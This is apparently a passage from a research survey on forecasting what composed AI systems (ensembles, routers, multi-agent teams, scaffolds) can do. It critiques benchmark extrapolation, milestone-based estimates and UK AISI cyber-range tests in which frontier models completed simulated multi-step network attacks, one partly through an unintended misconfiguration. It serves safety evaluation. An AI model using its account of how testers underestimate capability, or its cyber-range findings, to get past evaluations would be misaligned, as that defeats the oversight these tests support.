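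An aggregator that merges answers can solve a problem that none of its models solves alone, and so can a system that divides a task among models or has one model correct another's work. AlphaGeometry's language model and symbolic engine did this with proofs. Debate is a less obvious case, because the models can change their answers after reading one another's. Chen's ceiling applies to their final answers, which may include a correct one that no model gave at the start. For the same reason, testers who judge the safety of each model separately can miss what the models can do together.

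Merging two models' outputs can give a more accurate answer than either model alone. If the true value is 10 and the models estimate 8 and 12, their average is exactly right. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) averaged models' predictions of which parts of a text readers would pay attention to. The combination of five models and a simple rule based on position in the text beat the best single model by a small margin, 0.016 (interval 0.004 to 0.027). When the best model was also combined with the position rule, an average of the other four still beat it.

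Several recent systems have beaten their best member by much more. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) trained a coordinator for three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The combined system scored 88.4% on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 72.4% for the best of the three. On MMLU, it scored 82.7%, compared with 78.2% for the best single model.

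A system can beat its best member without exceeding the ceiling. If the three models' failures on HumanEval were independent, 96% of the problems would be solved by at least one model, and a perfect router could reach that score. The 88.4% could therefore come from coverage alone, without any of the synergy seen in AlphaGeometry.

Larger systems show gains too. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write instructions for more powerful models and decide which of them see one another's work. It outperformed each of those models on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and on GPQA. In *Collective Intelligence with Foundation Models* (2026), three models that criticised one another's solutions and then agreed on an answer did better than the strongest of the three, Hermes-4-405B.

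Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two commercial systems that coordinate frontier models. Fugu-Ultra has several models work together on each input, while the faster Fugu picks one. Sakana AI reports that both surpass the publicly accessible frontier models. Fugu's result is surprising because the routers that Chen and Lu and colleagues tested captured so little. However, the scores for the competing models come from their own providers, who may have used different scaffolds. Fugu also chooses again at each turn of a longer task, so one model can continue from another's work.

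TokenRhythm Technologies' *Agentic Routing* (2026) proposes choosing a model at every step of an agent's task, based on what has happened so far, including tool errors and failed checks. The company reports that its router maintained the quality of a strong fixed model while cutting costs by about 90% on one agent benchmark and 43% on another. If models can take over from one another partway through a task, records of which whole tasks each model completed alone no longer set an upper limit on the system's performance. Fowler and colleagues used one model for the whole of each agent task, and they note that switching between steps could produce larger gains.

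*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes the system with the largest verified jump, a visual puzzle solver that generates many candidate answers by reasoning in text, images and code, then has a judge choose among them by comparing the reasoning behind each. The solver scored 72.9%, compared with 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, the best standalone model at the time, and cost $38.99 per puzzle. Its score can't exceed the share of puzzles for which it generates a correct candidate. Because the system generates its own candidates, records of standalone models' answers couldn't have provided this limit in advance.

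The coordinator's training can matter as much as the models it coordinates. After one round of this training, the system of three 8-billion-parameter models scored 61.1% on MMLU, 17 points below its best member. After five rounds it scored 82.7%, more than 4 points above that member. The three models' solo scores were the same both times, so no one could have predicted from those scores whether combining the models would help or hurt.

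## Predicting agent performance from general benchmarks and task features

Most of the forecasts so far needed detailed records, such as which questions each model answered or how it performed in other scaffolds. A forecast that needs less data uses only a model's general ability and a few facts about the task, such as how many tools it involves.

### From general ability to an agent's score

A scaling law predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Developers usually fit one by training many models of different sizes. In *Observational scaling laws and the predictability of language model performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) instead used the benchmark scores of existing models. They found that one weighted combination of the scores, called the first principal component, accounts for about 80% of the variance among models, because a model that does well on one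 test usually does well on others. They used this and two smaller components to predict scores on other tests.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, reduced general ability to a single number, z, and related it to a benchmark score by an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

Each benchmark has its own fitted values of a and b. The curve is a straight line in logits, as in item response models, but it applies to a whole benchmark instead of a single task.

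To forecast next year's scores, they needed a value of z for models that didn't exist yet. They used the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena as z, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The best models' ratings had risen almost in a straight line over time, so they extended the line to a future date and converted the expected rating into a benchmark score.

They checked this method on 38 existing models by fitting it to the older ones and predicting the newer ones. For the best models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. Using the first principal component instead of Elo reduced the error to 8.2 points, but many frontier models lacked the necessary scores. Some test periods were only two months long, and none of the six benchmarks involved agents, so the check provides little evidence about how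 accurate agent forecasts would be a year ahead.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For the low forecast, they ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. For the high forecast, they added the best results that other teams had published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

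| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, expert baseline = 1) | 0.73 | – |

The forecast was that agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low elicitation. Better elicitation was therefore predicted to have the same effect as almost two years of progress in models.

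The gap on Cybench is much smaller, at 11 points. Pimpale and colleagues say this is probably because fewer people had tried to build good scaffolds for it. A developer who took 11 points as the most a better scaffold could add would therefore underestimate what the agent could do.

The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified appears to have been much too low. A later version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) added results on 20 of its tasks, from runs in early 2026. Gemini 3 Flash solved 16 tasks (80%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 15, each working as a single agent with seven tools and no prompt tuning for particular models. An agent with a true success rate of 54% would solve 16 or more only about 1.5% of the time. Picking the best of nine models makes such a result more likely, and these tasks may be easier than average, but two more models solved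 14 each.

The sample is too small to test the high forecast, since the 95% interval for Gemini's score runs from 60% to 95%. The results also have no bearing on Cybench or RE-Bench, which Kim and colleagues didn't use.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because they fitted almost all of them to models released before developers began training models to reason at length. That seems a likelier explanation for the miss than scaffolding, since the agents that beat the low forecast also used a fairly plain scaffold.

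### One agent or several

General ability alone can't show whether a task suits one agent or a team. Kim and colleagues tested this in the first version of their study (December 2025) with 180 configurations, covering nine models, each in five architectures, on four benchmarks. The latest version adds SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, for a total of 260 configurations.

The five architectures differ in how agents share work:

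- A single agent does everything itself.
- Independent agents work in parallel, and the system joins their answers at the end without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out work and combines the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate one another directly.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct communication.

The table shows average success rates across models. The figures for the worst teams on the first, second and fourth benchmarks were calculated from published percentage changes.

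| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 3 | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Finance Agent | 5 | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 4 | 57% | 35% | 17% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 16 | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench | 2 | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Teams helped most in finance, where one agent could read regulatory filings while another looked into news and a third assessed the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed to be done separately.

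Kim and colleagues meant to give every architecture the same budget by letting a single agent take more steps than each member of a team, but it isn't clear that they succeeded. Their implementation details list a limit of 10 steps for a single agent and a combined limit of 45 for the three workers in a centralised team. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and centralised teams 27.7. Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from the extra turns, while the losses in PlanCraft occurred despite them.

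### The regression and its 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues turned these results into a forecast by fitting a regression with 20 coefficients. Kim and Liu (2026) reported in a January blog post, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, that the regression explained 51% of the variance in scores and picked the best architecture for 87% of unseen task configurations. The latest version of the paper keeps the 87% but lowers the explained variance to 37% on held-out configurations. At 37%, the typical error is about four-fifths as large as it would be from always predicting the average score. The paper's conclusion still refers to 180 experiments and an explained variance of 89%, which don't match the rest of the text.

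These are the main terms, with predictors measured in standard deviations. The coefficient of 0.126 means that a model one standard deviation better on general benchmarks scores 12.6 points higher, all else equal.

| Term | Coefficient | Ordinary p-value | p-value allowing for shared benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent's score | 0.250 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Number of tools (logarithm) | 0.166 | <0.001 | 0.172 |
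| Model's general score | 0.126 | 0.008 | 0.059 |
| Single agent's score × number of agents | −0.236 | 0.004 | 0.105 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | −0.096 | 0.002 | 0.205 |

The ordinary p-values treat all 260 configurations as independent, but at least 40 of them share each benchmark, and no two benchmarks have the same number of tools. The regression therefore has only six points with which to estimate the effect of tool count, and it can't separate that effect from other differences between benchmarks such as Workbench and Terminal-Bench. Of these terms, only the single agent's score remains clearly significant once the p-values account for the shared benchmarks.

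The negative coefficient in the fourth row means that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. Kim and colleagues use it to derive their best-known rule, that coordination starts to lower performance once a single agent scores above about 45%. They divide the coefficient for the number of agents, 0.040, by 0.236, which puts the threshold 0.17 standard deviations above the average single-agent score. But the 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from a third of a standard deviation below the average to two-thirds above it. The calculation also changes the number of agents while holding overhead and efficiency fixed, which no real team could do.

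The evidence supports the rule's general tendency better than its exact 45% threshold. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored 45% or more in nine cases, and in all nine the same model did worse on average in teams. Of the nine cases below 45%, six did better in teams. Chance exaggerates this contrast because each score comes from 20 tasks, so a single agent that was lucky is likely to look better than its team. Workbench is an exception to the rule, where decentralised teams beat single agents even though the single agents averaged 63%.

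### Inputs known before the system runs

A forecast is useful for an untested system only if its inputs are available before anyone runs that system. The model's general benchmark score, the number of tools and the number of agents are all available by then. When the decision is whether to build a team of agents, a single agent's score can also be available, but someone has to run a single agent on the task to get it.

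Overhead, efficiency and error amplification don't meet the condition, because they come from runs of the assembled team. Efficiency is even calculated from the result the regression predicts, since it is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns.

Kim and colleagues suggest that practitioners use the published averages for these measurements, one for each architecture. That makes a forecast possible, but the averages then add no information beyond which architecture is used. A new architecture would have no published average.

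Leaving the measurements out costs very little accuracy:

| Inputs | Variance explained on held-out configurations |
|---|---|
| General score, tools and number of agents | 36.0% |
| Plus measurements of coordination | 36.3% |
| Plus single agent's score | 35.8% |
| Plus interactions between inputs | 37.3% |

The figure for the full regression had a standard deviation of about 17 points across parts of the data, so a gain of 1.3 points means little. The full regression also does worst of the four on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra coefficients. Its value is the highest, and lower values are better, but the paper cites the criterion as favouring the full regression. The little predictive power there is therefore comes almost entirely from facts available in advance.

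Error amplification differed greatly between multi-agent designs but was of little use for predicting success. Kim and Liu reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralised teams. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, which they estimated from token records. The failure rate of teams was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. In the regression, error amplification had no clear effect on success (p = 0.66).

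### Three new models

Kim and colleagues got the 87% by fitting the regression to some configurations and testing it on others from the same benchmarks. They also tried a harder test, forecasting how three newer models would perform on BrowseComp-Plus. All three had a general score of 75, so the regression gave them identical forecasts. That score was slightly above the range in the original data.

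| Architecture | Forecast for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Centralised | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralised | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The regression's average error was 7.7 points, but it did not identify the best architecture for any of the three models. It ranked the hybrid team first each time, though that team scored 6 to 9 points below the best architecture. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team did worse than a single agent.

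The simpler idea that weaker single agents gain more from teamwork fit these results better. The best team improved on GPT-5.2's single-agent score by 3 points and on each Gemini model's by 14 points.

These models differed by up to 11 points as single agents despite having equal general scores. The difference can be much larger. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both have a general score of 47 in the paper, based partly on estimated results, but as single agents on the 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude solved 14 and Gemini solved 3. Using each model's single-agent average on the six benchmarks instead of the general score raised the variance explained from 37% to 41%, but this requires first running the model as an agent on every benchmark.

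### Choosing a model for each module

Another approach is to measure how well each model does a particular job inside the system. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied pipelines with a fixed set of modules, such as one that writes an answer, one that criticises it and one that revises it. Choosing one of ten models for each of six modules gives a million possible combinations. Their method, LLMSelector, improves one module at a time, using another language model to judge how well each candidate model does that module's job.

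In their clearest example, a pipeline had to find one entry in a table of 200 and solve the sum written there, such as "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?" Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but wrongly treated 10.9 as less than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro always solved the sum correctly but often picked the wrong entry. When one model did both steps, Claude scored 0% and Gemini 30%. When Claude found the entry and Gemini solved the sum, the pipeline scored 100%.

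The models' success rates in the separate modules predict this result exactly, but their scores in the whole pipeline would not have suggested it. Chen and colleagues built the task themselves. The gains were smaller on four established benchmarks, where LLMSelector beat the best single-model pipeline by 5 to 9 points.

The table task also shows how changing one module at a time can fail. With GPT-4o mini in both modules, no single replacement improved the final score, so a search guided only by that score stopped there. LLMSelector could continue because its judge marked the entry Claude found as correct even when the final answer was still wrong.

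The method relies on monotonicity, the assumption that a better module never makes the whole worse. Chen and colleagues state it in three parts, each of which has to hold on every task:

- The system's result can only improve or stay the same when a module does its own job better.
- The ranking of models for a module is the same whichever models fill the other modules.
- Putting a better model in one module never makes another module do its job worse.

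If all this held, inability arguments would be much easier to make. A tester could find the best model for each module on a dangerous task and run only that assignment, because if it failed, the other 999,999 would fail too.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the second and third conditions don't always hold. Their proof that LLMSelector finds the best assignment also requires each task to have a unique best assignment. Since they score every result as right or wrong, exactly one of the million assignments would have to solve the task, which is rarely realistic.

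The second condition fails when how much a module helps depends on the other modules, as in the search agents that Chandradevan and colleagues studied. Using the trained version of Llama to decide when to search lowered the score when the reasoner was untrained but raised it when the reasoner was trained. A tester who compared the two versions of Llama using the untrained reasoner would therefore have chosen the wrong one for a finished system with a trained reasoner.

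Monotonicity on each task also doesn't guarantee that a module with a higher average score improves the system. Suppose three models answer ten true-or-false questions by majority vote. Two of them are both right on six questions and disagree on the other four. If the third model is right only on those four, it scores 40%, but the vote is right on all ten. Replacing it with a model that is right only on the first six raises the module's score from 40% to 60% but lowers the vote's from 100% to 60%. The vote is still monotonic on each question, because changing one model's answer from wrong to right never makes a correct vote wrong.

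Mixed teams in the study by Kim and colleagues may show something similar. They tested decentralised teams of three on BrowseComp-Plus, with a strong and a weak model from the same company:

| Company | One strong, two weak | Two strong, one weak | Three strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 51% | 56% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 48% | 45% | 43% |
| Google | 37% | 47% | 43% |

Replacing the last weak model with a strong one lowered the score by 2 to 6 points for all three companies. With about 100 tasks per team, chance could explain any one of these drops.

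## Estimating success at a whole task from success at its steps

An agent that fails a long task in every test may still have a small chance of succeeding. After 100 failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3%. If the true rate is one in a thousand, a tester would need 1,000 runs on average to see one success. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

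In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed estimating an agent's success rate at a dangerous task from its progress on parts of the task. They ran the whole task first. If no run succeeded, they measured the success rate at each step, and if the agent never got past some step, they measured how much help it needed from a human expert. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), using tasks easy enough that the true success rate could be measured directly.

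### Milestones and expert help

In the milestone method, the tester divides the task into steps that the agent has to complete in a fixed order. The agent attempts the first step many times. It then attempts the second step many times, starting each time as if it had already completed the first, and so on. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the success rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

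Suppose an agent passes the first of two milestones in 5 of 100 attempts, and the second in 5 of 100 attempts that start from the first milestone. The estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If that is the true rate, 100 runs of the whole task would produce no successes 78% of the time. The milestone attempts take about as much work in total as those 100 runs, because each covers only part of the task, but the standard deviation of their estimate is about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for the whole-task runs. Reliability engineers estimate the chance of rare failures in a similar way.

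The expert best-of-N method is for steps that the agent never passes. Each time the agent has to act, the model writes N possible responses, and the tester sorts them from most to least likely according to the model. A human expert picks the first one on the list that would make progress, and the run continues from there. If the expert picks the response in position i, the method multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). For a run with k actions, the estimate is:

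P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

If a task takes four actions and the expert picks the first, third, first and second responses, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/288, or about 0.35%.

These factors come from information theory. The values 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities for the position of the first useful response. Picking a position whose prior probability is p supplies log₂(1/p) bits of information. That is 1 bit for the first response and about 3.6 bits for the third. The method assumes that each bit of help the agent needs halves its chance of succeeding alone.

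### How the estimates compared with the true rates

Højmark and colleagues used ten harmless tasks, such as debugging a program or following clues through a series of folders. Each task had two to eight milestones. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four. The researchers ran every task 100 times from start to finish and made 100 attempts at each milestone. For the expert method, they used three runs per task, with 16 possible responses for each action.

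The full runs were graded in two ways. Strict grading required the right answer at every milestone, in order, while outcome grading required only the right final answer.

| Task | True rate, strict grading | Milestone estimate | True rate, outcome grading | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a simple program | 1% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging | 30% | 36% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 20% | 18% | 25% | 0.0% |
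| Collatz sequence | 72% | 67% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 38% | 32% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 39% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 73% | 77% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci number | 27% | 25% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 56% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0.4% |

Under strict grading, the milestone method worked well. Its estimated success rates averaged 44%, compared with a true average of 46%, and only one true rate fell outside its estimate's confidence interval. But strict grading counts only the runs that follow the tester's plan, and a safety evaluator needs to know whether the agent can do the task by any route.

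Under outcome grading, the true average was 58%. The milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the true rate was above the top of the interval. On two of those seven, it was less than 2 points above, which could be chance with 100 runs. On the scavenger hunt and the freon task, it was more than 25 points above.

The expert estimates averaged only 3%, even though excluding failed expert runs should have made them too high. They were also barely related to difficulty. The doubling task, which the agent almost always solved, got a lower estimate than the program-editing task, which the agent almost always failed.

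An inability argument based on either method could therefore have overstated safety. The top of a milestone interval bounds the agent's success rate only along one planned route, so it is not an upper bound on the agent's overall success rate.

### Why the estimates were wrong

The expert method's factor for each step is at most one-half, even when every response the model writes would make progress. The doubling task had eight first-place picks, so its estimate is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%. Adding a trivial action at the end, such as printing "hello world", would halve the estimate without making the task noticeably harder. Højmark and colleagues conclude that no formula could convert bits of expert help into a reliable success rate, because a long, easy task can need as many bits as a short, hard one.

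The milestone method's error has a different source. For a task with one intermediate milestone M, the true success rate has two parts:

P(task) = P(M) × P(task | M) + P(not M) × P(task | not M)

The milestone method assumes that runs that miss the milestone never succeed. Suppose an agent passes the milestone in 20% of runs and finishes the task in half of those, which gives an estimate of 10%. If the final answer is one of 12 options, the other 80% of runs can still succeed by guessing, which adds 80% × 1/12, or nearly 7 percentage points. Agents can also do the steps in another order, find a different solution, or complete a step without submitting its answer. In 33 of the 100 scavenger-hunt runs, the agent gave the right final answer without submitting every intermediate answer correctly and in order.

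The steps also aren't independent, because how an agent completes one step affects its chances on the next. Suppose an agent always finishes a two-step task if its first step leaves tidy code, and never does if the code is messy. If half of its successful first steps leave tidy code, its true success rate on the second step is 50%. A tester who starts every second step from a tidy solution written by a person would measure 100%, and would therefore estimate twice the true success rate for the whole task.

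Højmark and colleagues avoided this by starting each step from the agent's own successful attempts. This method works poorly when few attempts succeed. On the program-editing task, only 7 of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and the code they produced was poor. All 100 attempts at the second milestone started from those seven programs, so they provided less information than 100 independent attempts would have. Starting from a human-written program instead raised the estimate for the whole task from 0.1% to 4.3%, while the true rate under strict grading was 1%.

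Multiplying step rates works much better when every step is alike and there is only one correct path. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) forecast success at Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, from a random sample of its moves. The agents all followed the same strategy, so the correct move was known at every point. The error rate per move stayed stable as the puzzle grew, so it was reasonable to extrapolate from the sample to a much longer run. The error rate still has to be measured precisely. If any mistake ends the run, doubling the error rate from one in a million to two in a million lowers the chance of completing a million moves from 37% to 14%.

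### Knowing both halves of an answer

Step scores can also make a system look more capable than it is. A model may correctly answer that the Eiffel Tower is in France and that the capital of France is Paris, but fail to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of examples on which a model answers both parts correctly and the combined question incorrectly. Press and colleagues documented the gap in GPT-3 models in 2022, and the 2025 paper confirmed it in newer ones.

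*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 such chains:

| Model | First part | Second part | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 |

Multiplying the scores for the two parts predicts 19 or 20 correct answers for each model. A typical mistake was to stop halfway, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Earlier studies reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) suggest that this happens because the later layers of a model often don't use the intermediate answer, even when the earlier layers have retrieved it.

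The gap varies widely in size. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models that answered both parts of a question correctly still failed the combined question up to 18% of the time. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a model tested on a held-out group of people almost always failed to give the birthday of a person's friend, even when it could name the friend and give the friend's birthday separately. The gap evidently persists in small models and on unfamiliar facts, but these results don't establish how large it is in the strongest current systems.

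A simple scaffold should close most of the gap by prompting the model with the first question, inserting its answer into the second, and prompting it again. The model can already answer each question separately, so the scaffold only has to pass the answer along. A tester who used only the combined question could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

### Steps completed in cyber ranges

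Some evaluators now run the whole task and report partial progress alongside full successes, without using one to estimate the other. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent can attempt a complete attack. The attack in one range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

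In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions. Mythos Preview completed the whole task in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the task.

That average of 16 was a warning, but it did not determine how close Opus 4.6 was to completing the whole task. The average would be the same if every attempt stopped at step 16, for a completion rate of zero, or if half finished and half failed at the start, for a rate of 50%. If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at its first failure, an average of 16 would imply a completion rate of about 22%, and an average of 22 would imply about 46%. The actual results of 0 and 3 out of 10 are lower, but with so few attempts, either shortfall could be due to chance.

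Mythos Preview's averages also imply that its seven unfinished attempts reached about step 18. Those attempts alone would have made it look only slightly better than Opus 4.6.

A stalled attempt can also reveal little about how well the agent could do the later steps of a task. Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't show weakness at attacking industrial systems. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

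Tests of separate skills were not a reliable substitute for the ranges. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks every time under a tight compute limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the same limit, but completed the range The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's earlier count as 2 of 10, which shows how uncertain estimates from such small samples are.

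Open models show a similar difference. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the multi-step task The Last Ones. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that step counts can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or can't sustain a long plan. This matters for prediction because a better tool might fix the first problem, while a better scaffold might fix the second.

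Models may be getting better at joining steps together. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, described models that did well on individual tasks but failed when they had to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. Its scenarios use attack trees, which record what each action depends on and can represent several routes to one goal. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular reports that models can now chain individual tasks into full operations.

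Success at a whole task can rise abruptly from one model to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. Small gains on each step can produce such jumps because they compound over a long task.

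AISI tested the models with their safeguards off and without human defenders, and part of the models' success came from a route the designers hadn't intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the network's outer machines. A milestone estimate would have included the chance of taking over those machines, even though the models could skip that step.

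## Developmental and operational testing of weapons in the United States

Weapons are composed systems too. An armoured vehicle combines an engine, radios, sensors and guns with a crew, and every part can meet its specification while the crew still can't do its job. The US Defense Department therefore puts major weapons through both developmental and operational testing. By law, it can't skip operational testing just because a weapon did well in developmental testing.

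### Two kinds of test

Developmental testing checks whether the components and the system meet their specifications. The contractor, the government or both run the tests, usually under controlled conditions. *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, by Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, describes a process that can last years and includes tests of components, simulations, and engineering tests of more complete systems. The design may change several times during the process.

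Operational testing assesses whether typical users can carry out the mission under realistic conditions, with equipment built like the units the military will buy. Evaluators use the results mainly to judge whether a weapon is effective and suitable. A weapon is effective if its users can perform the mission against the threat they expect to face. It is suitable if it is reliable and available enough, works with its crew and with other systems, and doesn't need too much support. Operational tests are much shorter than developmental ones because they are expensive.

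Each military service has its own agency for operational testing. The National Academies trace these agencies to the early 1970s, when Congress began requiring reports of operational results. The Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to give the job to commands that were independent of a weapon's developers and its users.

Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production (the first small batches) until it has completed initial operational testing. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171*, a summary of the same law, adds that a contractor's employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests. Tests based only on computer models, simulations or documents don't count, so a developer can't satisfy the law with a prediction of how the whole weapon would perform, however accurate.

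Testing must be complete before a program goes ahead, but the weapon does not have to pass. Much of the requirement's effect therefore depends on who sees the results.

### The Sergeant York gun

In 1983, Congress created an independent office under the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to oversee these tests and report on them. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), lawmakers were concerned that the services weren't testing weapons adequately and that Congress wasn't getting the information it needed. According to a later letter from her office (2026), the Senate vote was 91 to 5, and the scandals behind it included the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York air-defence gun.

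The Sergeant York was an armoured vehicle meant to protect front-line troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army wanted it quickly, so the contractor combined existing parts, including a tank chassis, an adapted fighter-aircraft radar, and twin 40-millimetre guns. Defense Media Network calls the result a "hodgepodge" and argues that a new design would have been better and cheaper.

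The Sergeant York gun had problems well before its final tests. *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that the Army abandoned its planned reliability tests because the prototype it received was unacceptable. The contractor and the Army's own project manager directed some reliability tests instead, contrary to normal procedure. GAO testified the next year that a test begun in November 1981 had found that earlier deficiencies remained.

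Congress kept the programme alive on the condition that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger certify that the gun met the performance specifications in its contract. The new test office monitored the trials in 1985. Its director, Jack Krings, found the gun "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces during simulated combat", Time reported.

Krings answered an operational question, although Congress had asked a developmental one. A gun might hit the required share of targets at the required range and still fail to protect a moving column from helicopters that appear for a few seconds. Weinberger also gave an operational reason when he cancelled the gun that August. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985), he said it offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons and wasn't worth the extra cost. The Army had about 50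 of the vehicles by then, and the Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser* put the money already spent at $1.8 billion.

The Sergeant York did badly from the start, so it is not a clean example of a system that passed its developmental tests and then failed in realistic use. The operational trials added an assessment by an office outside the Army, which judged the weapon against its mission instead of its contract.

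### How often weapons fail operational tests

Failure was still common decades later. *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (DiPetto, 2008) reported that about half of the programmes that completed initial operational testing were not rated both effective and suitable. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) found that half of 52 major systems fell short on reliability between 2006 and 2011.

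Neither figure is quite the share of weapons that passed developmental tests and then failed operational ones. A programme can enter operational testing with problems that its developers already know about. DOT&E's figures for fiscal year 2014 separate these cases. In DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, a significant problem is one that would count against a weapon's effectiveness, suitability or cybersecurity. Of 48 programmes that had an operational test that year, 33 showed at least one such problem. The counts of individual problems cover only effectiveness and suitability:

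| Significant problem in an operational test | Number |
|---|---|
| Already known | 42 |
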